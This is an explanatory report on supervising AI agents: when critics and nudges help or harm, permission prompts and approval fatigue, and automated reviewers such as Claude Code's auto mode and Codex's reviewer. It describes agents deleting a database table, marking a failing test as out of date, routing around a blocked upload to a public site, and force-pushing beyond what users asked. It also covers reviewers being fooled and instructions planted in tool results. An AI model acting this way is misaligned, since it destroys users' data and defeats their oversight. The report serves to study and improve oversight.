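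When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The warning included the words "predicts this action may lead to task failure", attributed to the critic, and a request to reconsider. Each run was limited to 15 actions and three interventions. Both methods were used with the critic's raw risk score and with a score adjusted for overconfidence, making four variants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one article.

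| Agent | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64 | 38 | 35 |

In every spoiled run, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, straight away, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search set off another intervention, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer to 3% of questions on its own and 46% with interventions. A higher step limit might have saved some of those runs.

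The critic's accuracy made little difference. Qwen-3-8B scored 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when the harness intervened equally often at random. Raising the critic's threshold from 60% to 70% gave 54%, and a rule against intervening before the sixth step gave 53%. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but all of the policies scored below the 57% that the agent achieved without intervention.

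Even perfect prediction would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the gain if the harness intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Disruption would then be zero and the gain would be p·r, which would raise Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 65%, GLM-4.7 from 70% to 75% and MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 68%.

### Choosing between finished runs

An alternative is to let the agent do the whole task twice without interruption and keep the better result. Always choosing the better run would give the same agents scores of 68%, 77% and 75%, each higher than with perfectly timed intervention. If the two runs were independent, Qwen-3-8B would get at least one right answer 82% of the time. The actual figure was 68% because it tended to fail on the same questions both times.

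Actual methods of choosing between runs may fall well short of that ceiling. When Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose between one right and one wrong run, it picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, about as well as a coin toss overall. Choosing should be easier in programming, where automatic tests can compare the results. But running everything twice doubles the computation, and each run needs its own copy of whatever the agent changes.

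For the database upgrade, the developer could give two agents separate copies of the software and its data. Deleting the settings table in a copy would do no harm, and the developer could reject that version. Counting failed tests might not reveal the problem, though, because the agent in the example marks the failing test as out of date. If both agents misread the instruction in the same way, the developer would have no good version to choose, whereas one well-aimed nudge could still correct the run.

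### Less room for error as agents improve

A better agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. The condition for a gain can also be written as a limit on disruption:

d < r × p ÷ (1 − p)

| Failure rate without intervention | d must stay below |
|---|---|
| 89% | 8.1 × r |
| 50% | r |
| 20% | r ÷ 4 |
| 10% | r ÷ 9 |
| 5% | r ÷ 19 |

If an agent fails 20 tasks in 100 and nudges rescue a fifth of those failures, the developer gains four tasks. But if the nudges also spoil just 5% of the 80 successes, the developer loses four tasks, which cancels the gain.

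In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an observer running on GPT-5.2 helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The models worked on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults with automatic tests for the repair. With the observer, the share of faults repaired rose from 17% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 38% to 53% for Qwen3-Coder, and from 48% to 53% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also finished in fewer steps, which gave the observer fewer chances to help.

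A small pilot is also less informative for a good agent. With a 20% failure rate, 50 tasks include about 10 failures and 40 successes. If r is 20% and d is 5%, the developer would expect two rescued runs and two spoiled ones, and chance could easily change either number. The developer would need many hundreds of tasks to tell a small gain from a small loss.

### Nudges on longer coding tasks

Wang and colleagues also built a version of Wink that makes the agent wait for each check. They measured whether the repairs passed the tests, an outcome missing from Meta's study. Without nudges, GPT-5-mini repaired 145 of the 300 faults. It repaired 24% of the remaining 155 when checked every three steps, and 14% when checked every 15 steps. At every interval tested, it still repaired at least 88% of the original 145. Checking every three steps therefore added 37 repairs and lost at most 17.

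The gain was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 17% to 34% with a check every five steps. In both tests the observer ran on a stronger model than the agent, so some of the improvement may simply come from having a model that is better at programming help with the repair.

Advice at regular intervals can still do a lot of damage. *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi et al., 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, which checks a coding agent every five steps for problems such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to finish. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues built a similar periodic adviser and compared it with LivePlan, their own more restrained system.

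LivePlan first applies fixed rules that detect repeated actions, skipped stages such as testing, and unusually long stretches on one stage. It calls a model for advice only when a rule fires and at least five steps have passed since it last did so. The advice covers the next step rather than the whole plan. For the most serious problems, such as submitting a repair without testing it, LivePlan also blocks the action. Liu and colleagues also tested a third version, which used the same rules but sent only prewritten standard messages.

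The table shows how many runs each system rescued and spoiled on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems.

| Agent, with success rate alone | Periodic adviser | Rules with standard messages | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (22%) | 35 rescued, 16 spoiled | 25 rescued, 16 spoiled | 33 rescued, 2 spoiled |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (13%) | 42 rescued, 11 spoiled | 28 rescued, 13 spoiled | 38 rescued, 2 spoiled |
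| MiniMax-M2.5 (53%) | 22 rescued, 17 spoiled | 15 rescued, 15 spoiled | 21 rescued, 7 spoiled |

Assuming about 264 tasks per agent, as the reported percentages suggest, the periodic adviser had an r of about 18% and a d of about 19% across the three agents. LivePlan's r was nearly as high, at 16%, but its d was only 5%. If these rates held for an agent that failed 20% of the time, the periodic adviser would lower its success rate by about 12 points, and LivePlan would leave it roughly unchanged.

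Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to diagnose a run and advise on it tends to find a problem whether or not there is one. In one run, the agent had found the faulty code by step 10, but the periodic adviser concluded that it hadn't and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a repair only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to submit its work.

### Why Wink and the critic got such different results

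The 91% for Wink and the 12% for the ALFWorld pilot are both called recovery rates, but they measure different things. If a nudge ends a loop but the task still fails, Nanda and colleagues would count that as a recovery, while Vasudev and colleagues would not. Nanda and colleagues also don't report how often Wink derailed runs that were going well, and its recovery rate would look much the same whether its d was low or high.

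Run length matters too. The critic harmed agents that were about to answer in one or two steps. Wink checks every five steps, so it would not have started its first check by then. Nudges can still help early in a run. In all 244 runs that LivePlan rescued across two sets of tasks, the first intervention came in the first third of the run. In a 60-step job, an early intervention can still be based on a dozen steps of evidence.

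Wink also tells the agent what it did wrong, whereas the critic's warning said only that something might be wrong. Comparing LivePlan with its standard messages is useful here because the same rules detected the problems in both. The standard messages spoiled 44 runs in total and LivePlan spoiled 11. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested warnings about wrong values in tool calls. Specific feedback led to wrongful blocks in 2.9% of cases, less than a third of the rate for generic feedback. On unfamiliar data the rates were 13.2% and 15.9%, too close to show a clear difference.

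In the example, a generic warning during the seven test runs would not tell the agent to restore the code it had removed. The agent might reasonably conclude that the test was hopeless, mark it as out of date sooner, and delete the settings table sooner too.

Specific advice has to be correct, however, because agents often follow it. Liu and colleagues tested SAGE, a system that studies a finished run and writes a detailed plan for a second attempt. The plans sometimes gave exact line numbers or code that were wrong, and the agents followed them. SAGE rescued 63 runs and spoiled 60. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's warning with feedback from the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 50% to 54%, still below its score without interventions, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%. An agent's own model may add little to what the agent has already considered.

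In *Cadence*, bad advice was a bigger problem than ignored advice. In half of the 284 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the observer had misjudged the cause or given poor guidance. The agent carried out good advice incompletely in 39% of the runs and ignored it in only 3%. Meta's figure for ignored advice was 37%, but it comes from different agents and covers only cases where the misbehaviour continued.

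Some agents cope with interruption better than others. On HotPotQA, the same critic lowered GLM-4.7's score by almost nothing and MiniMax-M2.1's by 26 points. Newer models that already do well can also benefit from nudges. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that carefully timed advice raised Gemma-4-31B's success on ALFWorld from 75% to 83%. The small gains that Vasudev and colleagues calculated for perfect timing therefore apply to their agents and warnings, and other combinations can do better.

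### Rules for holding back

To test the timing of advice, Li and colleagues took 1,864 runs, went back to each step in turn, added one of four kinds of advice and let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 continuations. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, advice at a random step of a successful run lowered the success rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen3.6-35B. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since a run that had succeeded could only stay the same or get worse.

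They also found that the signals that best predicted failure were different from those that best showed where advice would help. On AppWorld, the two rankings of signals were unrelated for one agent and partly reversed for the other. Their system, VoS, learns from the measured effects of advice and has a harm budget, a limit on the share of successful runs it may disturb. It raised scores in all 12 combinations of task, agent and method tested, by 7.8 points on average. The gain for Qwen on AppWorld was only about one point, and training such a system requires many repeated runs.

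*Cadence* starts by checking the agent every five steps and adds two steps to the interval whenever the agent seems to be doing reasonably well. If the observer finds a serious problem, it discards the agent's proposed action, asks for another and returns to checking every five steps. The flexible schedule mainly reduced the number of checks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fixed interval of five steps gave almost the same success rate (42.0% against 42.3%) but needed about a third more checks. Letting the observer discard actions had a larger effect on the success rate, which fell to 35% when the observer could only advise.

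AgentTether, the system from Zhao and colleagues, has explicit rules that limit when it nudges an agent. It nudges only if it detects a definite sign of trouble, such as a loop or an unexpected deletion, and can connect the problem to guidance it already has. It spaces out its nudges and avoids repeating reminders. It chooses the least disruptive response available and stops nudging once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

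The system works on tasks that an agent has already failed. It analyses the failed run, puts advice at the start of the next attempt, and can then nudge the agent as it works. The later nudges are useful because agents gradually stop following the opening advice. In 173 attempts with opening advice alone, 99% of agents followed it at first, but 71% did by step 5 and fewer than half by step 13.

With opening advice alone, the agent succeeded on 39 of 83 banking customer-service tasks it had previously failed. Adding nudges raised this to 49. The nudges gained 13 of the 44 tasks that failed with advice alone (r = 30%) and lost 3 of the 39 that succeeded (d = 8%). On 14 airline tasks, they gained two and lost two. AgentTether relied on the benchmark to identify failed runs, and a developer without a reliable test of success would not have that information.

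The 13 banking tasks that the nudges helped averaged 11.3 nudges each, and the three they harmed averaged 29.3. In the harmful cases, AgentTether kept warning the agent about an action that the task required, and the agent kept making new plans instead of carrying it out. Three cases is a small sample, and a struggling agent will receive more warnings anyway, but the harm occurred even with the rules against excessive nudging turned on. A stricter rule could drop a warning if the agent has received it twice and still proposes the same action. That would have let these agents carry out the required action, but it would also let an agent that persists in a mistake delete the settings table, so asking a person would be safer when an action can't be undone.

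## Points at which a decision is held for review

A decision review point is a place in a run where a particular decision goes before a person or an automated reviewer. The permission prompt that appears before a command runs is the most familiar kind. A review point can prevent an action, which a nudge can't do reliably, so it suits decisions like deleting the settings table. Anyone who designs one has four choices to make:

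- Which decisions reach it. Claude Code originally asked about every command and every change to a file. A narrower rule might cover only commands that delete data.
- Who reviews. This can be the user, a colleague or a second model.
- Whether the agent waits. It can sit idle until the answer arrives or get on with something else.
- What happens if nobody answers. The harness can keep waiting, refuse the action, let it run or end the job.

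The last choice, what the harness does when nobody responds, is easy to overlook until a reviewer is away. Suppose the developer in the example leaves at step 30. If the harness waits indefinitely, the agent gets nothing done overnight, but the table is safe. If it treats silence as a refusal, the agent can continue without deleting anything. If it treats silence as consent, the agent deletes the table without anyone having reviewed the decision.

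### Actions, plans and finished work

A prompt about a single action is precise but gives the developer little context. At step 31 the developer would see a command that deletes a table, but couldn't tell from it that nineteen steps earlier the agent removed the code that reads the table's settings.

A plan shows how the steps fit together. If the agent had written a plan that included "remove the code for the old settings format", the developer could have corrected the misreading before any code changed. But an agent may write a good plan and still misread an instruction at step 12.

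Reviewing finished work takes one sitting, and the agent never has to wait. Software teams already do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reads before they become part of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers at Adobe receive finished pull requests from agents for web pages in more than 90 countries, and that Nuro runs research agents overnight and reads their pull requests in the morning. This is safe for code because a pull request changes nothing until somebody accepts it. But the settings table is in a database, so the table would already be gone by the time the developer reviewed the work at step 60.

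Claude Code's users respond very differently to plans and to single actions. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure doesn't prove this, because a careful reader would approve the same share if 97% of commands were harmless. A plan also gives people more to object to than a command does, including matters of taste.

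By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without their approval. Many of them had allowed any code in a language such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell command can. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

To measure people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier answers the prompts. The table was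 calculated from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

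The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But even early in a session they approved about five out of six, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but it probably wouldn't make them careful.

These figures have several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results a week before making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone paid to finish a task in a disposable environment might approve a command that would alarm them at work. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap is so large that the classifier probably does beat a typical user who clicks through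 prompts, but a careful engineer guarding their own database might do far better than 13.6%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live customer database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manual approval sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level.

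This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have caused more serious harm per session overall. Anthropic doesn't publish those rates. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

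### How an automated reviewer keeps the agent moving

Auto mode still reviews actions before they run, but it rarely makes the agent wait for a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The harness lets the agent read and search freely. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can reverse them through version control, software that records every change to the code.
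2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the classifier approves the action, it runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without evading the block.
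5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the harness ends the run.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

The second look in step 3 prevents most false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the full process would wrongly block about one call in a turn of 300, after which the agent usually finds another way.

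On very long runs, the limit of twenty refusals could cause the harness to interrupt the user when nothing is wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would receive twenty wrongful refusals over about 5,000 harmless calls.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier into approving an action, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far. But without the results, the classifier can't check anything that appears only there. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

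*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI has for Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 times it would have stopped under manual approval.

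### What automated reviewers miss

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

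In the example run, the classifier would probably block the table's deletion, because the developer never mentioned deleting anything and asked for continued support of the old settings files. But if the developer had added "and tidy up whatever we no longer need", the classifier might have treated that as permission. The classifier also wouldn't check the misreading at step 12, because removing code from a project file counts as an ordinary edit.

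Codex's reviewer has a similar gap. If the example's database were a file inside the project folder, the agent could delete the table without leaving the sandbox and therefore without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. They also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

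Automated reviewers also have to withstand deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates don't predict how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

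In another test that Anthropic commissioned, outsiders planted instructions in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but the classifier accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without it.

### Keeping a person on high-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its earlier article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 17% of the real cases. Those rates may be acceptable if a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, but not if it destroys data that would take 40 hours to rebuild. A person may also know things missing from the classifier's input, such as that a table has no backup.

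In the tester study, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they were answering one routine prompt among dozens. The study didn't test a rare prompt that looks different from the others and concerns something the reviewer is responsible for, so its result may not count against this advice. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do push back when the question seems worth their time.

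Even an inattentive reviewer can be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. The earlier rule for deciding when to check an alert assumed that checking always prevents the harm. For a reviewer who catches only some mistakes, the rule becomes:

chance that something is wrong > cost of checking ÷ (cost of the harm × share of mistakes caught)

Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes per check and catches 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did. Checking a deletion that could take 40 hours to fix is worthwhile if at least one in about 160 such deletions is wrong. For a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix, the error rate would have to be at least 147%, which is impossible, so the check is never worthwhile.

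Some actions are too risky to leave to a classifier's judgement. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own rules, so the booking-software company could add one against deleting customer data.

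### Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility

AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article from a design studio, sorts decisions into four cases by how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo them. It recommends asking a person in only one of these cases.

| | Can be undone | Can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Let it run, keep a log and make undoing easy | Let a fixed rule decide |
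| High stakes | Let it run and list it in a digest for later | Ask a person first |

The article gives no measurements for this scheme, but it would remove most of the prompts that people approve without reading. A routine message announcing that a test has started is an example of a low-stakes action that nobody can undo. Applied to the example run, the scheme gives these results:

| Decision | Stakes | Can it be undone? | Review |
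|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source files | Low | Nothing to undo | None |
| Step 12: removing the code that reads old settings files | High | Yes, through version control | Digest |
| Steps 20–26: changing the test's set-up | Low | Yes, through version control | None |
| Step 27: marking the failing test as out of date | High | Yes, through version control | Digest |
| Step 31: deleting the settings table | High | No | Person, before it runs |

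The developer gets one interruption in 60 steps. Step 27 is easy to misclassify because the change is small and the developer could reverse it in seconds. But the failing test was the clearest sign that the upgrade had broken something.

An action can also become harder to undo over time. The code removed at step 12 is easy to restore at step 13, but by step 60 other changes may depend on its absence. If the company has released the software by then, some customers may already have lost access to their settings. The digest is useful only if it reaches the developer before the release.

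A harness also can't judge reversibility from the command alone. Deleting the table is irreversible only because there is no backup. If the agent makes a backup at step 30, the developer can undo the deletion, and the decision can go in the digest. For the same reason, Anthropic now gives its classifier some facts about the situation. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private, because the same command could be routine or a leak. Before the agent discards unsaved changes, the classifier checks what would be lost.

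The form of an action is also a poor guide to its stakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Terminal commands usually give the agent more power than clicks do, but they are often easier to log and inspect. A rule that matches the words "delete table" would catch the deletion in the example, but would miss it if the agent deleted the table by clicking "OK" in a graphical database program.

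### Reviewing without making the agent wait

Even a decision that needs a person doesn't always have to stop the agent. The agent can prepare the action and leave the final step to the reviewer, for example by saving an email as a draft. In the example, the agent could rename the settings table instead of deleting it, then run the tests as if it were gone. If something still needs the table, a test may fail, and the agent can quickly restore the old name. The developer can delete the renamed table weeks later, once it's clear that nothing needs it.

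The agent can also carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If all the remaining work is independent, the time left is the longer of the wait and the work, rather than their sum. In the example, 29 steps remain after step 31, which take about five minutes at ten seconds each. If the developer answers after an hour, carrying on saves only five minutes. With three hours of work left, it would save the whole hour.

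This saves time only if the agent correctly judges which work doesn't depend on the decision. It can update the installation notes whether or not the developer approves deleting the table. But if it writes new code that assumes the deletion and the developer then refuses, it has to redo that code.

Batching collects several decisions for review in one sitting. AI Guild Blue argues that people will properly read a digest at nine in the morning, but not the same items as three interruptions within twenty minutes. That seems plausible, though someone faced with 60 items and an "approve all" button may read no more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. A digest should therefore be short, and it should arrive before the agent has built a day's work on a mistake.

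An undo function removes the need for approval if somebody notices the mistake in time and the function can reverse everything the action changed. In the example, version control would restore the code but not the table. Some email programs make sending briefly reversible by holding each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send".

### Showing the reviewer the real action

A prompt that describes the action wrongly can mislead the reviewer. Prompts often take their wording from the agent or from the web page it is using, and an attacker may be able to influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to save a money transfer as a draft. The page has a single button labelled "Save draft", but hidden form fields make it transfer 5,000 to a stranger. With an ordinary prompt, the user sees only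 a request to save the draft and approves it.

Irshad and colleagues built a prompt that doesn't rely on the label or on the agent's account:

1. Just before the agent clicks, the browser reads the form itself and extracts the type of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount.
2. A program compares these with what the user typed. It marks the action as high-risk if the user never named the recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked the agent to read something.
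3. The browser displays the details in its own interface, which the web page can't alter. The default answer is to refuse.
4. If the user approves, the program checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser. If either has changed, it cancels the action and asks again.

They tested this on 13 kinds of attack and 11 ordinary tasks, using several models.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
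|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card gives people better information, but it hardly reduces how often they have to answer. It appeared 0.94 times per ordinary task, compared with once for the ordinary prompt.

The test used a fixed rule in place of a human user, and with the card, the rule refused every action marked as high-risk. The 0% shows that the card identified the attacks, but not that a person would have read it. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands shown to them in plain text. An accurate prompt is clearly better than a forged one, but people can still ignore it.

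The same idea would help in the example. An agent that has misread its instructions might sincerely describe the deletion as "removing an obsolete table". A prompt built from the database itself might read "Delete settings for 3,100 customers, last changed yesterday, no backup". The developer would then have an obvious reason to refuse, even without knowing about the misreading at step 12. Irshad and colleagues cite parallel work on such prompts for coding agents, but say that its author hasn't tested it with live agents and that it asks for approval too often.

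### How OpenAI's always-on agents ask for review

Review is harder to arrange when an agent has no fixed working hours. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working in the background on goals their user has set. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot can do on its own and can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

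Some actions still need the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT's new Wallet feature also require approval. With OpenAI's earlier workspace agents, teams could require approval before an agent sent an email or created a calendar entry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. Judged by how easily each action can be reversed, the email needs approval more, since a user can delete a calendar entry.

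AI Guild Blue reports that the guidance at launch told users to always review consequential work, and left a few tasks, such as changing a password, entirely to them. General advice like this requires users to work out which of a dot's many actions are consequential, and relies on them still reading carefully when one comes up.

The refund example also shows why the right default depends on the decision. A price-match offer may expire while the user is asleep or on holiday. If the dot treats silence as a refusal, the user could lose $300. If it treats silence as consent, it contacts a shop in the user's name without permission. A rule set in advance, such as "claim any price match worth more than $50", would avoid both problems. For the settings table, refusing by default is the obvious choice, because keeping the table until morning does almost no harm.

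## When people step in, and what they need to see

A review point interrupts the agent where a designer chose to put it. People also step in unprompted, because something on the screen looks wrong. If those moments follow a pattern, a system could learn it and ask for help at about the time its user would have taken over. Attempts to build such a system have had modest results so far. People disagree about when an agent needs help, and the screen often shows no sign that anything is wrong.

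### Why people take over

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each of them did 20 web tasks with an agent in the browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as checking the trade-in value of a video game, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted every action before taking it, and the person could let it go ahead, pause it or take control. The resulting collection, CowCorpus, holds 400 runs and marks each point where control changed hands. The runs are short, at seven to nine steps on average, and people took about one action for every five by the agent. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, nearly three times what its own averages imply, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

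People stepped in for three main reasons. Some wanted to get the agent out of a loop or correct a mistake, such as a click on the wrong menu. Others stepped in because the agent was going against a preference, often one they had never stated. For example, participants noticed that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only once the agent started shopping for it. The rest took over because the agent couldn't operate the page, or because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

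Huq and colleagues also sorted the participants into four styles of supervision:

| Style | How often they step in | When | Do they hand control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom; they finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Nearly always |

The researchers told the sorting program to make four groups, so the number four is not a finding. With 20 people, each group also averages only five. The differences between groups still matter to anyone who wants to learn from interventions, because a hands-off user who says nothing for a whole run may be satisfied or may not be looking.

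### Predicting the moment

Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. People had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below are derived from the published rates.

| Predictor | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 other steps | Steps classified correctly |
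|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained | 12 | 55 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained, best setting for catching interventions | 21 | 74 | 64% |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 | 188 | 24% |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61% to 63%, meaning percentage points over untrained versions of the same models. Those untrained models did far worse than a program that never asks for help, and the trained Gemma model is only as accurate as that program. It is still more useful, because it catches about a fifth of the interventions and half of its requests come at the right step, but people would have to make most interventions without being asked.

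The researchers also built the trained models into a working agent, which asked for help only at the predicted moments. Users rated it 36.8% higher, averaged over six questions, than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Only 16 people tried the new agent, four of them returning participants and 12 who had never used the earlier version, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The new agent also interrupted less, and users may have preferred that regardless of the timing. On the test steps, the trained models asked for help about once every 15 steps. Comparing the new agent with one that asked equally rarely but at random moments would show how much the timing contributed. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic this way.

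### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers far more people in less detail. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

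These two trends fit together, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while someone who has stopped approving actions can only correct the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, rather than stopped supervising. That is plausible, but the data are consistent with other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change is just people finding the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction, and people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session. The figures also don't measure whether the interruptions came at good moments or improved the work.

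Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and for 500,000 turns that ended with the agent stopping. The most common were:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
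| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval for an action | 11% |

Many of these interruptions don't indicate a mistake. If a system learned from every interruption, it would wrongly infer that the agent had made a mistake when a user stopped it because they had got enough help. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, tries to separate interruptions that indicate a mistake from those that don't. It counts a message as pushback if the user corrects or rejects the agent's work, stops the agent mid-turn, or changes the approach because of what the agent did. Answering the agent's question or adding information that the agent couldn't have had doesn't count.

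The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, because the agent has information about its own uncertainty that an onlooker lacks. But Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong time.

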